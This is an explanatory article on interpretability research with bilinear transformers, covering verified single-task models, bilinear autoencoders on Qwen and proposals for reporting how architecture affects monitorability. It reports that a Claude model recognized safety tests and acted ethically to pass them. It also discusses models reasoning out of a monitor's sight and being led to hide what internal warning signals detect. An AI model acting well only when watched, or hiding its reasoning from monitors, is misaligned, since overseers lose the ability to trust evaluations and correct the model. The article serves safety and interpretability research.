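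Riggs also argues that a safer but more expensive design would be worth demonstrating because AI accidents may make people more willing to pay for safety. But Riggs can't yet interpret a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small, and so doesn't present the design as a safe alternative and puts interpreting the models ahead of measuring how they scale. If a hundred people worked on the approach instead of the four or five Riggs counted, only a few of them would need to study scaling.

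With so few people involved, the lack of a readable language model is weak evidence that one is impossible.

### Verified models for single tasks

How reliable a model needs to be depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. Riggs contrasts mathematical proofs with self-driving cars. A model that writes proofs can fail often, because a checker can reject the bad ones, but a car's mistakes can kill people.

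For tasks of the second kind, Riggs proposes small bilinear models that each do one job, such as helping to run an electric grid or a bank. Developers would train such a model directly or by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They would work out its algorithm from the weights before relying on it. Riggs hopes these models would be profitable enough to draw investment away from unreliable general-purpose AI. During an international pause on AI development, countries could also share the benefits of such models without revealing how they were made.

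Nobody has verified a language model in this way, though. The most complete analyses are of small image classifiers. In language models, the best-known example is the "not good" circuit, which is hand-picked and only partly explained.

A readable model isn't necessarily reliable, either. The three-layer house-number classifier is fairly readable, yet it gets about 15% of test images wrong. To verify a model, engineers also need a precise statement of what it should do, which is easy to write for addition modulo 113 but very hard for driving.

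The task-specific proposal is more plausible where the requirements are numerical, such as keeping a grid's voltage within set limits, and where the model needs few concepts. It doesn't depend on understanding language models in general. Riggs also suggests interpreting models trained on biological data to learn which genes regulate which others. This use is less demanding, because biologists could test a suspected link in the laboratory before relying on it.

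Riggs and Dooms hope that AI systems will eventually do much of the interpretive work. They point out that researchers can check the results by testing whether a simple description reproduces a model's behavior. But they think researchers first need to clear up their own confusions and build better tools.

### Stand-ins for ordinary models

Even if nobody ever deploys a bilinear model, researchers could use one as a simpler system for developing methods and ideas. Riggs, Dooms and their coauthors make this argument for their work on tensor similarity in case the models turn out to perform worse. The approach is useful only if the lessons also apply to the models that people do deploy.

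Riggs argues that they should, because the feed-forward layers are so similar. Bilinear and SwiGLU neurons both multiply two projections of the input, *a* and *b*, but a SwiGLU neuron first shrinks *a*, most strongly when *a* is negative:

| a | b | Bilinear neuron | SwiGLU neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1.76 |
| −2 | 1 | −2 | −0.24 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | 0.24 |

Neurons in both designs can push the output in either of two opposite directions, depending on the signs of the projections. A model can therefore use one neuron for two things that never occur together, such as two words that can't both come next. Riggs expects both designs to favor this arrangement.

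In the last two rows, where *a* is negative, the SwiGLU neuron is nearly off, while the bilinear neuron is as active as in the earlier rows. A mechanism that depends on turning neurons off could therefore exist in the SwiGLU model but be missing from the bilinear model studied in its place.

Bilinear layers also resemble modern layers more closely than ReLU layers do in how sharply their output can change. A ReLU layer's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers have no such limit because they multiply two functions of the input. For example, x² rises by 3 between x = 1 and x = 2, but by 201 between x = 100 and x = 101. Riggs therefore warns that findings from older designs, such as the discovery that fine-tuning can remove a model's normalization, may not hold for current models.

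Riggs expects larger differences in attention, because bilinear heads spread their weights over more tokens.

Evidence from other architectures is mixed on whether mechanisms carry over from one design to another. Arora and colleagues found that models with different designs, trained on the same recall task, solved it in different ways. But Zeng and colleagues moved a query-building block from a model with one kind of recurrence into a model with another, and it mostly still worked. No one seems to have published a direct test, which would be to find a mechanism in a bilinear transformer, predict that an ordinary transformer has it too, and then look for it there.

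A member of OpenAI's interpretability team makes a similar case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) for models trained from scratch to have small circuits. In 2022, researchers traced GPT-2 small's ability to pick the right name in a sentence to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The new models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The OpenAI researcher accepts that such models can't scale to the frontier, but expects that fully understanding a model the size of GPT-1 would show researchers how to build an understandable GPT-2.

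As the researcher acknowledges, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier team had to explain a model that nobody had designed to be readable. One suggested remedy is to train "bridges" that tie the new model's internal values to those of an existing model on a narrow range of text. Gradually converting a standard model's layers to bilinear ones, as Pearce and colleagues did with TinyLlama, gives less direct evidence about the original model, because the result is a different model.

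### Bilinear autoencoders on a standard model

The algebra can also be useful even when the language model isn't bilinear. In May 2026, Dooms and colleagues described bilinear autoencoders trained on the activations of an ordinary Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector x, while a bilinear one reconstructs the table of all products xᵢxⱼ. For x = (1, 2), the table has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The autoencoder builds this table as a sum of symmetric matrices, one for each feature. Each feature has its own interaction matrix, so an analyst can use eigendecomposition to calculate exactly which activation vectors make the feature positive or negative.

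Dooms and colleagues compared three versions:

- **Atomic** features each use one squared projection.
- **Composite** features combine a few squared projections from a shared list.
- **Quadratic** features have no such restriction.

In every layer tested, the quadratic version reconstructed activations best and the atomic version worst, which suggests that single directions miss some of the structure in the activations. However, the quadratic features each spread over many dimensions, while five dimensions captured most of the composite features well, so the features were low-dimensional only when training required it.

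Some of the composite features have recognizable geometry. One places uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place comes next. Dooms and colleagues chose these examples by hand.

The features also depend on the training settings. When Dooms and colleagues changed only how strongly training favored sparse activity, individual features agreed by 15 to 50%, while the overall structure the autoencoders captured agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. This is a reason not to treat any one set of features as the set the model actually uses.

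These calculations use the autoencoder's weights, not Qwen's, so they describe patterns in the values Qwen produces but don't explain how its attention and feed-forward layers produce them. In the bilinear TinyStories model, the interactions between features came from the language model's own weights.

The results also don't show that Qwen uses the features. The obvious test is to remove a feature and observe what changes, which Dooms and colleagues leave to future work. The autoencoder also can't distinguish x from −x, because both vectors have the same product table. Qwen's later layers can, because their SwiGLU neurons respond differently to opposite inputs.

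### Analyzing standard models after training

Many researchers think safety work should concentrate on models that companies already use. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team writes that even near-complete reverse-engineering seems far out of reach, but that partial understanding has already proved useful.

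Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, partly because the model recognized the tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The team did not need a new architecture or a full account of the model's computation to do this.

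The DeepMind team also recommends judging methods by practical tasks rather than by technical scores. In 2024, they spent much of their time improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error and learned less than they had hoped. In their tests, classifiers built on sparse autoencoders mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data. The same advice applies to bilinear models. A low-rank matrix is not in itself a safety result, though the backdoor test comes closer to a practical task.

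Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change and now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to monitor models' internal activations. Developers can already do this with a standard model, but they would have to train a bilinear replacement first.

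The OpenAI researcher replies that partial methods may stop working without warning. If developers don't know why a method works, they can't tell which changes to a model will break the method. A reader of the post adds that relying on an internal warning signal creates an incentive for models to hide what the signal detects. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the signal instead of suppressing it.

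The OpenAI researcher also wants knowledge that will apply to future AI systems, which may be very different from current ones. This is a reason to study bilinear models for general insights, but not to develop methods that work only when every step is a polynomial.

Another reader of the OpenAI researcher's post argues that full human understanding of a model is unattainable, because a perfect answer to any question about it requires ruling out hidden structure that would make the answer wrong. The error bound for a single bilinear layer partly rules out such structure, but the bound for a deep network can be too loose to help.

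A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, who had left it out of a 2021 list of open safety problems, replied to the DeepMind post that this outcome was entirely foreseeable. Another commenter worried that researchers who demand a clear route to impact will miss important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. On that view, having a few people work on bilinear models is a reasonable bet even without a convincing plan for deployment, but this is not a reason for developers to rely on the designs.

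### Reporting how architecture affects monitoring

Architecture also affects how well people can monitor a standard model's written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that AI companies make this information public in three ways:

1. **Architecture reports.** Companies would regularly report how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, with opaque serial depth as the suggested measure. The reports would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes.
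2. **Evidence on monitoring.** Companies would publish their evidence on how well people can monitor these models. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report their findings.
3. **A published policy.** Companies would state which designs they think could greatly increase hidden reasoning, what evidence would reassure them about such a design, and how they would weigh performance against monitorability.

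Outside evaluators may not need to see a secret architecture. Redwood Research suggests that they could instead interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. Including prototypes matters because abandoning a design costs a company less before it has invested heavily in it.

The measure of depth is incomplete because several copies of a model could exchange internal values that nobody can read while adding little to the total depth. The proposal therefore also includes stress tests. In one, a model attempts a harmful side task during ordinary work, and a monitor reads its reasoning and tries to detect the attempt.

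These reports could count against some linear-recurrent designs. In a companion document, Redwood Research notes that Kimi K3, whose recurrent layers belong to the DeltaNet family, has significantly more depth per layer than more standard transformers, and calls this somewhat concerning. However, comparing designs by depth alone can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a similarly high figure, which Redwood attributes to a flaw in the definition, because the model's long chains of operations involve very little computation.

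A bilinear transformer should have about as much depth as a standard one with the same number of layers, because a computer can add up the terms of its attention memory in pairs.

Redwood Research also proposes auditing games, in which auditors try to explain a model's misbehavior, whose cause the organizers already know. Researchers could use these games to test whether auditors do better with the weights of a bilinear model than with the usual tools on a standard one. The games would be informative only if the bilinear model could misbehave in realistic ways, and Riggs's models of about 500 million parameters are probably too small for that.
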